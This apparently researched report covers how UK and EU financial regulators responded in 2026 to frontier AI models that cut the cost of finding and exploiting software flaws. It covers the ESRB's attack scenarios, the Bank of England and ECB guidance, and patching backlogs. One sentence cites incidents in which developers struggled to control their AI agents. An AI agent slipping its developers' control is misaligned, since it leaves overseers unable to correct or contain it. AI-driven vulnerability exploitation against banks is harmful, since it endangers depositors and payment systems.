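Defenders can have the tools to find vulnerabilities but too little incentive to use them. Suppose a flaw in a shared software component exposes each of 50 banks to an expected loss of €1 million, and finding it would cost €5 million. No single bank would pay for the search, although it would save the group €45 million after costs. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms may for this reason do too little to find and disclose vulnerabilities, especially when many share the same code or supplier. They see this as a direct reason for authorities to organise joint scanning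 and information-sharing.

Companies also pay outside researchers to report flaws, through programmes known as bug bounties. Aldasoro and colleagues note that most such programmes are cutting payments now that AI has made flaws easier to find. The cuts may be sensible for each company, but they weaken one of the incentives to report flaws instead of selling them to criminals.

Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion using a different approach. In their model, institutions that can infect one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the amount of harm each could pass on. The IMF note also predicts that private spending on security will fall short of what society needs. All three works rely on a standard economic argument, and none measures the shortfall at real banks.

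### From an outage to a loss of confidence

An outage becomes a financial problem when it stops money from moving. A bank that cannot receive payments may run short of cash to make its own, and the banks waiting for those payments may then run short too. A bank that needs cash quickly may sell assets at a discount. If several do so at once, prices fall, and other holders of the same assets make losses even though nobody attacked them. The IMF's blog post *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (7 May 2026) describes how extreme losses could lead to funding strains, doubts about solvency and wider market disruption.

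Depositors can speed up a crisis by withdrawing their money. The ESRB thinks that repeated disruptions, even short ones, could make the system look fragile and lead people to move their money to banks or countries that seem safer. In its formal warning, it lists bank runs as a possible result in severe cases, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). In the simulation by Leytes, letting 0.5% of customers a day withdraw their money from disrupted banks raised the loss in the worst 5% of simulation runs by roughly 18%. In this model, which uses invented balance sheets, withdrawals amplify a crisis already under way.

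The ESRB gives no example of a cyber attack that set off a run, which makes this the most speculative step. A cyber attack may also be less likely than bad loans to start a run, because a bank whose computers are down may still be solvent, and a central bank can lend to a solvent bank that is short of cash. But those loans have to go through payment systems, which may themselves be the target. Customers also cannot easily tell a temporary outage from a failing bank, especially if someone is spreading false stories about it. According to Income Magazine, the ECB's November review suggested that banks tell their customers to keep enough cash at hand in case their bank comes under attack.

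Damage could also build up gradually, without a major incident. A bank that must spend more on security every year has less to invest in its business and earns lower profits. In the ESRB's view, this could weaken shareholders' confidence and leave the bank more exposed to other shocks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, found that several weaknesses, including stretched share prices and heavy borrowing in equity markets, had become more likely to surface at the same time. A cyber attack would do more harm in these conditions than in a calm market.

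### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB wrote three hypothetical scenarios of increasing severity to show how these steps might combine. It did not assign a probability to any of them.

| | Erosion of trust in smaller institutions | Strategic intelligence gathering | Disruption of core infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Organised criminals and profit-seeking groups with state links | Highly capable states and their intelligence services | States with second-tier cyber capabilities |
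| Aim | Theft and ransom | Long-term espionage | Disruption and loss of public confidence |
| Targets | Small and medium banks, non-bank firms, crypto companies | Large EU banks, central banks and supervisors | Payment, clearing and settlement systems, the largest institutions |
| Outcome | Money moves to larger banks and abroad | Loss of secrets and of competitive position | Severe damage to the whole EU financial sector |

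In the scenario about smaller institutions, the attacks remain isolated and most banks lose little. One bank fails and goes into resolution, the process by which authorities wind down or restructure a failing bank, and several crypto companies go bankrupt. The wider harm comes from the reaction to the attacks. Depositors move from small banks to large ones as a precaution, and rating agencies downgrade smaller banks as a group, so borrowing costs rise even for well-protected small banks. The ESRB wrote the scenario in the present tense, so its statement that a growing share of recent attacks show signs of frontier AI is part of the fiction.

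The espionage scenario involves no outage. Within three months, intruders have access to most large banks and financial authorities. Banks notice oddities but dismiss them as harmless, and several central banks remain sure that nobody has broken in. Foreign competitors gradually use the stolen information to win tenders and market share. Outsiders would find such espionage very hard to confirm or rule out, because a successfully infiltrated system looks the same as a healthy one.

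Only the scenario about core infrastructure ends in a systemic crisis, and it requires many things to go wrong together. In it, a hostile state obtains a fully working frontier model. Intelligence agencies learn of this but wrongly expect the state to attack military and energy targets. Instead, it breaks into payment and settlement systems and prepares a disinformation campaign. Fearing that the model will leak, the state attacks early, then deliberately leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in. Backup arrangements cannot cope, and European institutions have neither comparable models nor a common way to share signs of intrusion. A change at any of several points, such as better intelligence or working backups, could keep the damage far smaller.

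### Why earlier attacks stayed local

In 2024 the IMF wrote that cyber incidents "thus far have not been systemic", in a report quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024). The ESRB likewise describes most past incidents as isolated events that impaired one institution and left the wider system intact. It says this was because attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped, large coordinated attacks took a lot of time and money, and few attackers targeted the financial system as a whole.

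The evidence that AI is making attacks cheaper is fairly good, since testers have measured what models can do and what they cost to run. Cheaper attacks will probably be more frequent, and more will overlap by chance. But AI does not give attackers a reason to bring down the financial system. Criminal gangs make their money from banks that can still pay, and a state that trades with Europe would suffer from a collapse there. The ESRB's worst scenario therefore depends at least as much on whether a hostile government wants to cause a collapse as on the AI tools it has.

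The most direct figures available suggest that the new AI models have not yet harmed banks on a noticeable scale. According to Income Magazine's account of the ECB review, malicious acts made up a relatively small share of the major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between early 2025 and September 2026, and most had little impact. That period includes more than five months after the Mythos announcement. The figures are of little use for judging the risk of rare, very large attacks, because most periods of this length would not include one.

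The ECB also judges that euro-area banks generally have strong cyber security, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (*ЕЦБ предупреди за опасни кибератаки с ИИ*). ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić nevertheless expected attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term, because financial firms face higher costs and more restrictions when they adopt the latest AI for defence.

The IMF blog post identified two other protections that banks still had in May. The most capable models were not widely available, and closed software written for the financial industry was harder to attack than open-source code. The post expected both to weaken quickly. Access has since widened, with GPT-6 Astra on general sale, although OpenAI's public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The protection from specialised software is harder to judge. Adrian and colleagues still count it as a mitigating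 factor, but they also write that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised code written in programming languages that few human attackers know. Many banks run their core systems on such code and have benefited from how few people can read it.

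## What have UK authorities told firms?

UK authorities have responded to the danger of AI-enabled attacks mainly by telling financial firms to apply existing rules faster and more thoroughly. Their central document is a joint statement to all regulated firms and financial market infrastructures, issued on 15 May 2026 by the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and HM Treasury, the finance ministry. The authorities wrote that current frontier models can already do more than a skilled practitioner could, faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. They expected the risks to grow, especially for firms that had underinvested in basic security.

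The comparison with skilled practitioners fits AISI's test results better than it fits attacks on real banks. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee made this distinction in July.

### The joint statement

The authorities want boards and senior managers to understand frontier AI well enough to set the firm's direction and oversee the staff who control its risks. They also say that spending should reflect the threat, including the added exposure from systems their makers no longer support, and that firms should consider whether they have appropriate insurance.

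In the most demanding passage, the authorities say firms should be able to sort, rank and fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale," and automate the work where appropriate, while limiting the operational risks of doing so. They set no deadline in days and left firms to decide how to balance fast patching against careful testing.

For third-party risk, firms should be able to identify, monitor and manage the outside applications, code libraries and services in their networks, including open-source software. They should also be ready to fix large numbers of flaws that others discover. This depends on good records, because a bank with 2,000 applications can't begin patching a newly announced flaw in a common library until it knows which of them contain it.

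The authorities said firms should control access, secure their networks and safeguard data to limit what an attacker's model can reach and the damage it can do. They added that firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can work at a speed comparable to the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* lists further guidance they recommended from the National Cyber Security Centre, including advice on preparing for a "patch wave".

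The authorities wrote little about response and recovery beyond asking firms to recover quickly and to read a set of effective practices from October 2025. The Bank, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, had published these almost six months before Anthropic announced Mythos. According to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025), the regulators drew the practices from firms' own assessments of their resilience. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) reported that most of the examples came from large, complex firms, but the regulators thought the principles would often suit others.

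The most mature firms had stopped defining their impact tolerances by time alone and added measures such as the value and volume of affected transactions. A tolerance measured only in hours does not distinguish a six-hour outage on a quiet Sunday, which might delay a few thousand payments, from one on the last working day of the month, which could hold up salaries and house purchases.

The regulators also hoped the practices would prompt boards to ask better questions. FIN's *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery* (2025) lists three: how sure the board is that important services can stay within tolerance, whether the firm tests itself against the right scenarios, and whether it has a clear plan for rebuilding systems and data after an attack. The advice on rebuilding still applies because a plan is useful however the intruder got in, but the test scenarios are more likely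 to need revising.

### A duty to act, but no new expectations

The authorities wrote that firms "need to take action", but added in a footnote that their note "is not intended to introduce new expectations". The duty to act comes from rules already in force. The UK's operational resilience rules require a firm to stay within its impact tolerance for each important service during severe but plausible disruption, and what counts as plausible changes when attackers get better tools.

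On 9 July, the Bank's governor told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that faster, more scalable and more complex attacks raise the bar for what is a "severe but plausible" scenario (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). Suppose a bank allows itself 24 hours to restore payments, and tests show it can do so in 18 after losing one data centre. If losing both data centres and a key supplier on the same day becomes plausible, and recovery from that would take three days, the bank no longer meets the rule, even though the rule's wording has not changed.

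Lawyers read the statement similarly. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) says it clearly signals how the FCA expects firms to interpret and apply existing rules. *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* (Hopkins, 2026) calls it a recalibration of firms' approach to cyber risk.

A firm cannot breach the statement, which sets no deadline or penalty. To punish a firm, a regulator would have to show that the firm had broken an underlying rule, and the statement would probably serve as evidence of what the firm should have known. After 15 May, a bank could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen fast, AI-driven attacks. But the footnote and the cautious wording help firms defend themselves. A bank that considered AI-enabled defences and decided against them for good reasons has done what the authorities asked on that point. "More quickly" is also hard to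 enforce without a starting point or a target.

Regulators have been slow to set more specific expectations. In the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*, a report on tests of firms' cyber defences, they said they intended to start consulting in the second half of 2025 on how firms should manage cyber and technology risk. In July 2026 the Bank still described that consultation as upcoming, though it now planned to cover issues relevant to frontier AI. Binding rules that set stricter timelines for reporting incidents and bring closer scrutiny of third-party risk take effect in March 2027, according to CIR Magazine's *Incoming FCA rules prompt call to test cyber response*. Faster reporting will give regulators better information about attacks, but it does not make firms patch faster.

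### Repairs in days or hours

UK authorities have come closest to setting a target for repair times in guidance from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings financial firms together with public authorities. The Bank of England and UK Finance co-chair the group, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped develop the guidance. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), dated 4 June, reports the group's view that repair times may need to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases hours.

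The median organisation in Verizon's data, which covers all sectors, took 43 days to fully fix a listed vulnerability, so finishing within a week would mean working about six times as fast. CMORG advised firms to set targets according to risk and did not claim that every flaw needs such speed.

FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) summarises the recommended controls. The table matches some of them to the five areas of the joint statement.

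| Area of the joint statement | What CMORG recommends |
|---|---|
| Governance | Give an executive clear ownership, enter AI-linked security risks in the risk register, and train senior leaders |
| Vulnerabilities | Agree emergency repair routes in advance, use other controls where immediate patching is impossible, and report how exposed the firm is and what it has fixed |
| Third parties | Strengthen contracts with critical suppliers, contact them early, and plan for coordinated patching across connected systems |
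| Protection | Remove unnecessary services, restrict privileges, isolate or retire old technology, and govern AI tools as if they had privileged access |
| Response and recovery | Train front-line analysts, support them with AI under human oversight, and explore automating the first steps of containment |

CMORG also advised firms to update their risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk a board is willing to accept, so that it explicitly supports rapid repairs and the trade-offs with keeping services available. Otherwise, an engineer who wants to take mobile banking offline at noon to install an urgent patch may spend hours looking for someone with the authority to agree. Deciding in advance when an interruption is acceptable lets the engineer begin at once and costs far less than new security software.

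The guidance is a baseline that CMORG expects to revise. Firms have no legal duty to follow it, but it carries weight with supervisors because the Bank helps run the group.

### The July Financial Stability Report

In July the Financial Policy Committee strongly endorsed the joint statement and explained why it expected the pressure to last. The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report, which sets out the committee's views, cites evidence that AI was already adding to repair work. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reported 1,596 to its maintainers. Much of the repair work may therefore still lie ahead, though the candidates are unconfirmed and many may be harmless.

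Two companies' own products offer firmer evidence. Palo Alto Networks' May security update covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, up from fewer than five in a usual month, and the company said frontier models scanning its code found most of them. Mozilla reported fixing 423 Firefox bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Aldasoro and colleagues found a smaller, sixfold rise in Firefox security fixes, perhaps because the two counts include different bugs or use different baselines.

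The committee added that failed updates could make the volume of patches a systemic risk, even if models never learn to attack well-defended targets reliably. It advised firms to plan for the possibility that more frequent patching may be permanent.

The committee then set out three indicative scenarios. In the best case, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and the backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. This requires that models do not rapidly become better at attacking, that attackers do not quickly obtain them, and that firms adapt in time. Even then, constant patching would strain firms, take money from other investment and leave many of them dependent on a few AI developers.

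In the intermediate case, large firms adapt but smaller ones and many suppliers lag behind. The danger comes from a shared supplier, piece of software or essential service such as telecoms. Its owner might cause the disruption by shutting it down as a precaution. In the worst case, models improve quickly, attackers get them through leaks or open-weight releases, and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog then rises sharply, and disruption could spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement.

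The ESRB's scenarios centre on attackers and their aims, while the Bank's depend mainly on how quickly firms can repair flaws. Supervisors can influence repair speed, so the Bank's scenarios are more useful for deciding what to ask of firms. But they give less weight to whether anyone wants to bring down the financial system.

Small firms buy more of their technology from outside suppliers, so it may be simpler. But the committee thought their shortage of staff and money might strengthen the case for shared defences. It welcomed work by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, on a plan for a national capability that would use advanced AI for defence.

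The July report also raised the possibility of stricter expectations. The Bank is considering whether the most critical systems need stronger recovery options than firms have now. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls a system from scratch on clean, isolated machines to avoid relying on anything an intruder may have altered. Another is a stand-in facility, a separate system that provides a minimum level of service while the main one is down. Either would be expensive, and the Bank has so far presented them only as examples.

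Firms cannot rebuild their suppliers' systems, but the UK's critical third party regime lets regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly once the Treasury has designated them. On 9 July, three months after the Mythos announcement, Bailey said he expected designations within days. He added that authorities must also consider important suppliers that fall short of the threshold for designation.

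### Simulations and live tests

The Bank has not published results of a simulated AI-enabled attack on the financial sector. It told the Treasury Committee in April that it was working to include AI scenarios in several kinds of cyber and operational tests, and in July it still described this as work in progress. It now thinks the tests should give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through shared suppliers.

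The nearest existing exercise is the 2024 cyber stress test. According to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025), firms that provide or use wholesale financial services modelled suspected, confirmed and prolonged attacks affecting the settlement of transactions, and estimated the effects on operations, finances and confidence. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reported that the Bank and the PRA concluded that customers may have no substitute for a wholesale payment service during an outage. The test did not examine whether AI makes such an outage more likely.

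Regulators also require systemically important firms to undergo CBEST tests, which resemble DORA's penetration tests and take place on a firm's live systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* describes these as tests of protection, detection and response. Unlike AISI's ranges, they involve real networks with people defending them. A CBEST test in which the attackers used a frontier model would therefore be one of the best ways to find out whether such a model can get past a bank's defences.

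American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reported that, in the 2025 analysis, which predates Mythos, firms often failed to configure their systems securely and keep them that way. These were some of the country's most important financial institutions, so weak basic security is not confined to small firms.

### What firms had and had not done

The FCA published its multi-firm review, *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, on 2 September, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). It gives the fullest public account of how firms were responding, summarising what they told the regulator about using, testing and preparing for the new models. The FCA again added no rules, guidance or expectations.

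Some firms had begun using frontier models to search their own systems, often in small trials to test whether the firm could handle the results. Some had asked suppliers whether they were using AI to find flaws, how they checked the findings and how fast they could fix the flaws. After seeing models chain minor flaws into a serious attack, several firms had changed how they rank vulnerabilities, giving more weight to the disruption a complete attack could cause and less to each flaw's severity score.

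Firms told the FCA that AI models were finding vulnerabilities faster than the firms could respond. Even after specialists discarded many of the results, enough real flaws remained to strain the teams that repair software, test patches and approve changes. The models also exposed weak access controls, incomplete maps of system dependencies, and poor procedures for managing vulnerabilities. The FCA concluded that organisational readiness was the main challenge.

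Firms also reported that a model's usefulness depended less on the model than on its "harness", the tools, controls, information and human checks around it. Without a harness, a model could produce a long list of technically possible flaws that nobody could verify or rank. Stanislav Fort of Aisle had made a similar argument. TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* reports that the Bank published an article on building harnesses on the same day as the review.

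Firms' experiences in the review support the concern about growing backlogs, but they don't show how widespread the problem is. The FCA relied on firms' own reports and did not publish how many firms were involved or how long their repairs took. Firms already testing frontier models may be better prepared than the rest of the sector, in which case the review would understate the problem.

There is little other public evidence that firms have changed their practice. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that many firms were already using the latest models available to them for defence, but he gave no figures. Supervisors know more because they assess individual firms' preparedness, but he said they cannot publish firm-specific information. Sector-wide data on how long firms took to fix flaws before and after April 2026 would be better evidence. If repair times had fallen while the number of flaws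 rose, that would show firms were adapting.

In its next assessment, on 26 November, the Bank of England reported that cyber and operational risks had risen significantly and were becoming a more prominent threat to financial stability. It cited more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models and recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control their agents. These developments make the best case from July less likely, because it assumed that models would not rapidly become better at attacking and that attackers would not quickly obtain them.

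The November report also covered shared technology. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, in the Bank's view, recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. This may be the hardest advice to follow for a small bank that buys its technology from one supplier because it cannot afford its own specialists.

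## What have EU authorities told banks?

EU authorities made their main response to frontier AI on 7 July 2026. The ECB published a letter to the chief executives of the roughly 110 large banks it supervises directly, asking each for an action plan by 31 October. The same day, the ESRB issued a formal warning about the danger to the financial system as a whole. The letter mattered more to banks in the short run because it set a deadline, which UK authorities had not done in their joint statement in May.

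### How the ECB's position developed

In April the ECB's supervisors were only asking banks about their preparations. By 13 May Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, was urging banks to speed up patching under DORA (Cygnus, 2026, *ECB warns banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattack risks*). Later that month the ECB brought the banks together to discuss what the new models meant for them.

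In a speech in Zurich on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026) set out the ECB's reasoning. He said that banks' years of work on security had made them costly to attack and pushed many attackers towards less well-prepared sectors. He said no cyber attack had yet threatened the survival of a major bank, but he expected the new models to cut the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, possibly by orders of magnitude. If banks have been safe partly because they were expensive to attack, cheaper attacks make them less safe even if their defences are as good as before.

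He went further than the Bank of England in saying that current evidence suggested the models might work even against defences once considered state of the art, but he cited no test that showed this. The published results better fit the Bank's more cautious reading that tests do not yet show models reliably defeating well-defended targets.

Elderson wanted boards to treat the matter as a strategic problem for the whole firm and to use their banks' strong current profits to invest. He accepted that small and medium-sized banks would find this harder to afford but called that "no reason for inaction". He announced that the ECB would write to all the banks it supervises and follow up with individual ones.

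The ECB presented this as consistent with its existing policy. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament on 25 June, it said that cyber and operational resilience had been among its priorities since 2020.

### What the letter asks for

In her letter to chief executives, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, supervisory board chair Claudia Buch (2026) says the models greatly increase the speed and scale of existing risks rather than creating entirely new ones. She describes this as a long-term shift that does not depend on any single tool. She says each bank should assess without delay what the shift means for it and draw up a comprehensive action plan with concrete measures, funding, staff, the people responsible and a timetable. The plan goes to the bank's Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national officials who supervise that bank from day to day.

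An annex lists six areas that the plan should address. It also suggests actions in each area, but only "for consideration", so a bank can choose other means.

| Area | Examples of what the ECB suggests |
|---|---|
| Exposed systems (short term) | Identify all software, including open-source components; reduce and monitor everything reachable from the internet |
| Patching (short term) | Prepare for more frequent and larger batches of patches; staff the work adequately; speed up approval of urgent changes |
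| Detection (short term) | Watch access logs and network traffic more closely, especially around critical systems |
| Governance and suppliers (short term) | Check that budgets and staffing are sufficient; find out how ready suppliers are for faster patching |
| Layered defences (longer term) | Divide networks into zones; verify every user and device continuously; replace or shield outdated systems |
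| Recovery and cooperation (longer term) | Rehearse fast, large-scale attacks, including ones that use zero-days; share information with other banks |

The ECB wants banks to repair their internet-facing systems first, then their cloud and internal ones. This order makes sense when there is too much to fix at once, since outside attackers reach the internet-facing systems first. But Buch also tells banks to assume that intruders will get through and to remember that some attacks start inside the network.

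The letter sets no target for repair times. However, the guidance in its second annex includes the UK's CMORG document, which says repairs may have to be completed within days or even hours. The ECB recommends this document but has not adopted it as its own standard.

Buch also suggests that banks consider whether their wider attitude to risk, "including origination policies" (policies on making new loans), still fits the threat. She does not elaborate, but a manufacturer that could lose a month's production to ransomware is a riskier borrower than its accounts show, and a bank with many such customers could lose money in an attack even if its own systems were unaffected.

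To free staff for this work, the ECB moved its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to adjust inspections case by case, and possibly the timing of older repairs unrelated to the six areas. Where supervisors had already found weaknesses within those areas, banks were still to fix them without delay. Postponing the questionnaire helps banks because the specialists who fill it in are often the ones who would plan the patching. However, the ECB will get its regular data on IT risk five months late, in a year when it would be especially useful.

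### What could happen to a bank that does not comply

The letter sets out a supervisory expectation, not a new rule. Its legal basis is DORA, whose requirements Buch calls "highly relevant and valid" in the new conditions. The law firm Linklaters, in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026), describes the ECB as using DORA as leverage. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, calls the letter a "material escalation of supervisory expectations" in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026).

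Buch mentions no penalty for a late or inadequate plan. The ECB would more likely act on the weakness behind a bad plan than on the plan itself. A bank with no working process for managing vulnerabilities is probably in breach of DORA whether or not it has answered the letter. Under the 2013 regulation that made the ECB a banking supervisor, it can order a bank to strengthen its controls, hold more capital or restrict its business, and it can fine banks for some breaches. It usually starts with milder steps, such as a poor score in the bank's annual review or a request to fix the problem by a certain date.

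The plans also give supervisors specific commitments to check, which they lacked before. A general instruction such as "patch faster" is hard to enforce, as the UK statement shows. But if a bank writes that it will replace an unsupported payment server by June 2027, its supervisors can ask in July whether it has done so. Because each bank in effect sets its own deadlines, a cautious one may promise less than it could do, and the ECB will have to compare plans to notice. Buch says the ECB will analyse all the plans together to identify trends and problems, and share its conclusions with the banks.

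### What an ESRB warning is in law

The ESRB used the weaker of its two formal instruments when it issued its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). Under Regulation 1092/2010, which created the ESRB, an authority that receives a recommendation must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. The recipient of a warning does not have to do either. The legal bases cited in the warning are Articles 3, 16 and 18 of the regulation, which cover issuing and publishing warnings, but not Article 17, which contains the duty to act or explain. The ESRB has promised to reassess the danger every quarter and consider further action.

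The ESRB's warning is "of a general nature", meaning it is not directed at a particular country, company or group of banks. Most of its requests concern public authorities, so banks will mostly notice it through their supervisors. It asks supervisors to make sure that payment and settlement systems are protected, that banks' boards are committed to dealing with the risk, and that supervision takes the new models into account. It also asks public and private operators of key systems to review their security. *Technology, Media and Telecommunications (TMT)* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, concludes that the result is "intensified supervisory expectations rather than new legal duties."

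The ESRB's board adopted the text on 25 June, twelve days before publication. The text already refers to the ECB's request and the 31 October deadline, so the two institutions had evidently coordinated. The ESRB also raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

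The ESRB identifies the authorities' own skills as one of the weak points. Authorities have to decide what to expect of banks and how to test them while the models keep changing. Verena Ross, chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), had made a similar admission in April, saying that national and EU supervisors "need to up our game", according to Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026).

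### "No fully effective mitigation framework"

The most quoted judgement in the ESRB's documents is that no fully effective mitigation framework exists. In its warning, the ESRB writes that attacks hitting many institutions at once could permanently raise systemic cyber risk, and that no fully effective framework is available for that case. In the longer report published with the warning, it writes that this rise has already happened. The warning's conditional claim is easier to defend, because no such attack has occurred.

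Taken literally, the judgement is not very strong, because hardly any framework is fully effective. The reasoning behind it matters more. Supervision works mostly bank by bank, which does little about flaws in shared software. The EU also has a framework that helps authorities coordinate and exchange information during a major cyber incident, but it does not find or fix flaws. It grew out of a 2021 ESRB recommendation. The ESRB thinks an effective response would have to involve AI developers, software makers, security firms, open-source volunteers, banks and authorities, but it has not yet worked out the arrangements.

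The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, welcomed the ESRB's warning on the day it appeared but sounded more confident about the rules. ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026) describes DORA and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as "a solid foundation." In a joint statement some weeks later, the three authorities judged the existing rules still fit for purpose, provided that firms did not rely on them passively, according to PostTrade 360's *ESAs press financial firms to get ahead of frontier AI’s cyber risks*. They also accepted that AI-related disruption could spread to the wider economy if it lasted several days or hit several institutions at once, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

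These positions are compatible, because rules can set the right requirements for each firm and still leave gaps between firms. They still imply different remedies. If DORA is enough, supervisors need to enforce it more strictly, but stricter enforcement against banks would not close any gaps in shared software.

The ESRB's other main judgement is that attackers will have the advantage in the short to medium term. The report again puts this more strongly than the warning. It calls the advantage "decisive", while the warning says only that attackers' gains are likely to outweigh those of defenders, whose benefits should arrive gradually over the next few years. The ESRB bases this judgement on the constraints banks work under, not on a count of successful attacks. It also assumes that attackers will obtain models as good as those defenders were using under controlled access, which it considers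 likely eventually, through leaks, theft, independent development or open release.

In June, the attackers' advantage was a forecast. The forecast is reasonable given the short lag AISI measured between open-weight and closed models, although Kimi K3's weak results at writing exploits suggest that the most dangerous skill may spread more slowly. Many EU banks also had no access to the strongest models, which removes part of the head start that controlled access was supposed to give defenders.

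### Do the rules on testing slow down defence?

Article 9 of DORA requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, carry out and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. The ESRB acknowledges that such processes may slow urgent patching but calls them necessary for stability.

Suppose a bank's committee for approving changes meets every Thursday. A patch arrives on a Friday, and the testers finish with it on Monday evening. It then waits until Thursday for approval, which is about as long as the testing took. Letting a manager approve urgent patches by phone would save almost three days at little extra risk, while shortening the tests would make an outage more likely.

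DORA does not require a weekly committee. The more detailed rules that supplement it let firms make emergency changes, including patches, and document and approve them afterwards. Some of the delay that people blame on regulation therefore comes from how banks have chosen to comply, perhaps to be sure of satisfying inspectors. The ECB's letter addresses this delay. Buch asks banks for change procedures that allow rapid repair according to risk while keeping systems stable, and wants them to write the same into their contracts with technology suppliers.

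Testing is harder to shorten. More automated tests would help, but old core systems often lack them. The ESRB describes the trade-off between speed and stability but does not say which a bank should put first, and it does not propose relaxing the rules on testing. The ECB's letter does not resolve this either, so a bank that rushes a patch and causes an outage cannot be sure how its supervisor will judge the decision.

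Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, said in Paris on 2 December that regulators could eventually consider deadlines for installing security patches, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Deadlines would specify how quickly banks must patch, but they would also make it harder to balance speed against testing, because a bank could break one rule by patching too late and another by testing too little. A workable deadline would probably have to apply only to the most dangerous flaws in the most exposed systems, and allow a bank to isolate a system it cannot safely patch in time.

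### What stress tests and penetration tests can add

In 2024 the ECB ran a cyber resilience stress test on 109 banks, 28 of which went through a more thorough assessment. The test examined whether banks could respond to and recover from a severe but plausible incident, which makes it more relevant to fast AI-enabled attacks than a test of prevention would be. It provides little evidence on whether a bank could handle many patches at once.

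Elderson reported in June 2026, as a sign of progress, that banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the weaknesses the exercise had identified. More than a quarter remained open about two years later, although some may require large projects such as replacing old systems. In her letter, Buch told banks to address these weaknesses, among others, without delay, but the pace so far suggests that many will not be fixed quickly.

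DORA's three-yearly penetration tests come closer to a real attack, but their results can quickly go out of date. A bank that passed in March 2026 was tested before Mythos became public and may not face another test until 2029. The ESRB says it will consider whether testing frameworks and supervisory expectations need to reflect the new models. Supervisors could adapt the tests without new legislation by having testers use frontier models, or by testing banks that look weak more often.

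### Smaller banks and national supervisors

The ECB's letter did not go to smaller banks, which national authorities supervise. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, uses short "spotlight" inspections, which let the same number of staff visit more banks but will miss problems that only a long examination would uncover. The Bank of Spain gave its advice less forcefully, in its spring 2026 financial stability report.

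The governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, Christodoulos Patsalides, has warned of an "inflation of cyberattacks". Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026) reports his figures for publicly disclosed attacks that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure. There were around 800 worldwide in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and almost 200 in the euro area, a sixfold rise. These increases came before April 2026, so they cannot be evidence of what Mythos-class models have done. The counts also depend on what victims disclose, and new reporting rules can raise them.

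### After the October deadline

Banks' plans were due by 31 October. The ECB does not appear to have said how many arrived on time, or how good they were. Buch discussed them with the European Parliament's economic committee on 1 December. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, which carried a Reuters report in Arabic, she said that attacks on euro-area banks had increased considerably over the past year. Attacks had also become faster and more severe, she said, but what banks need to do to protect themselves had not really changed. She said the ECB would share good practices with banks once it had reviewed their plans.

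Good practices are not binding. Elderson explained in June that a bank can comply fully with the law without following them, as long as it takes another approach that suits its own risks. The ECB's collective conclusions from the plans will therefore probably be advice, and any firmer demands will come through each bank's own supervisory team, where outsiders can rarely see them.

Buch said that attacks are rising, while the ECB's November review found that malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents. Both can be true if banks fend off most attacks. DORA also changed the thresholds for reporting incidents, so the figures for 2025 are not directly comparable with earlier ones, as Elderson warned in his speech.

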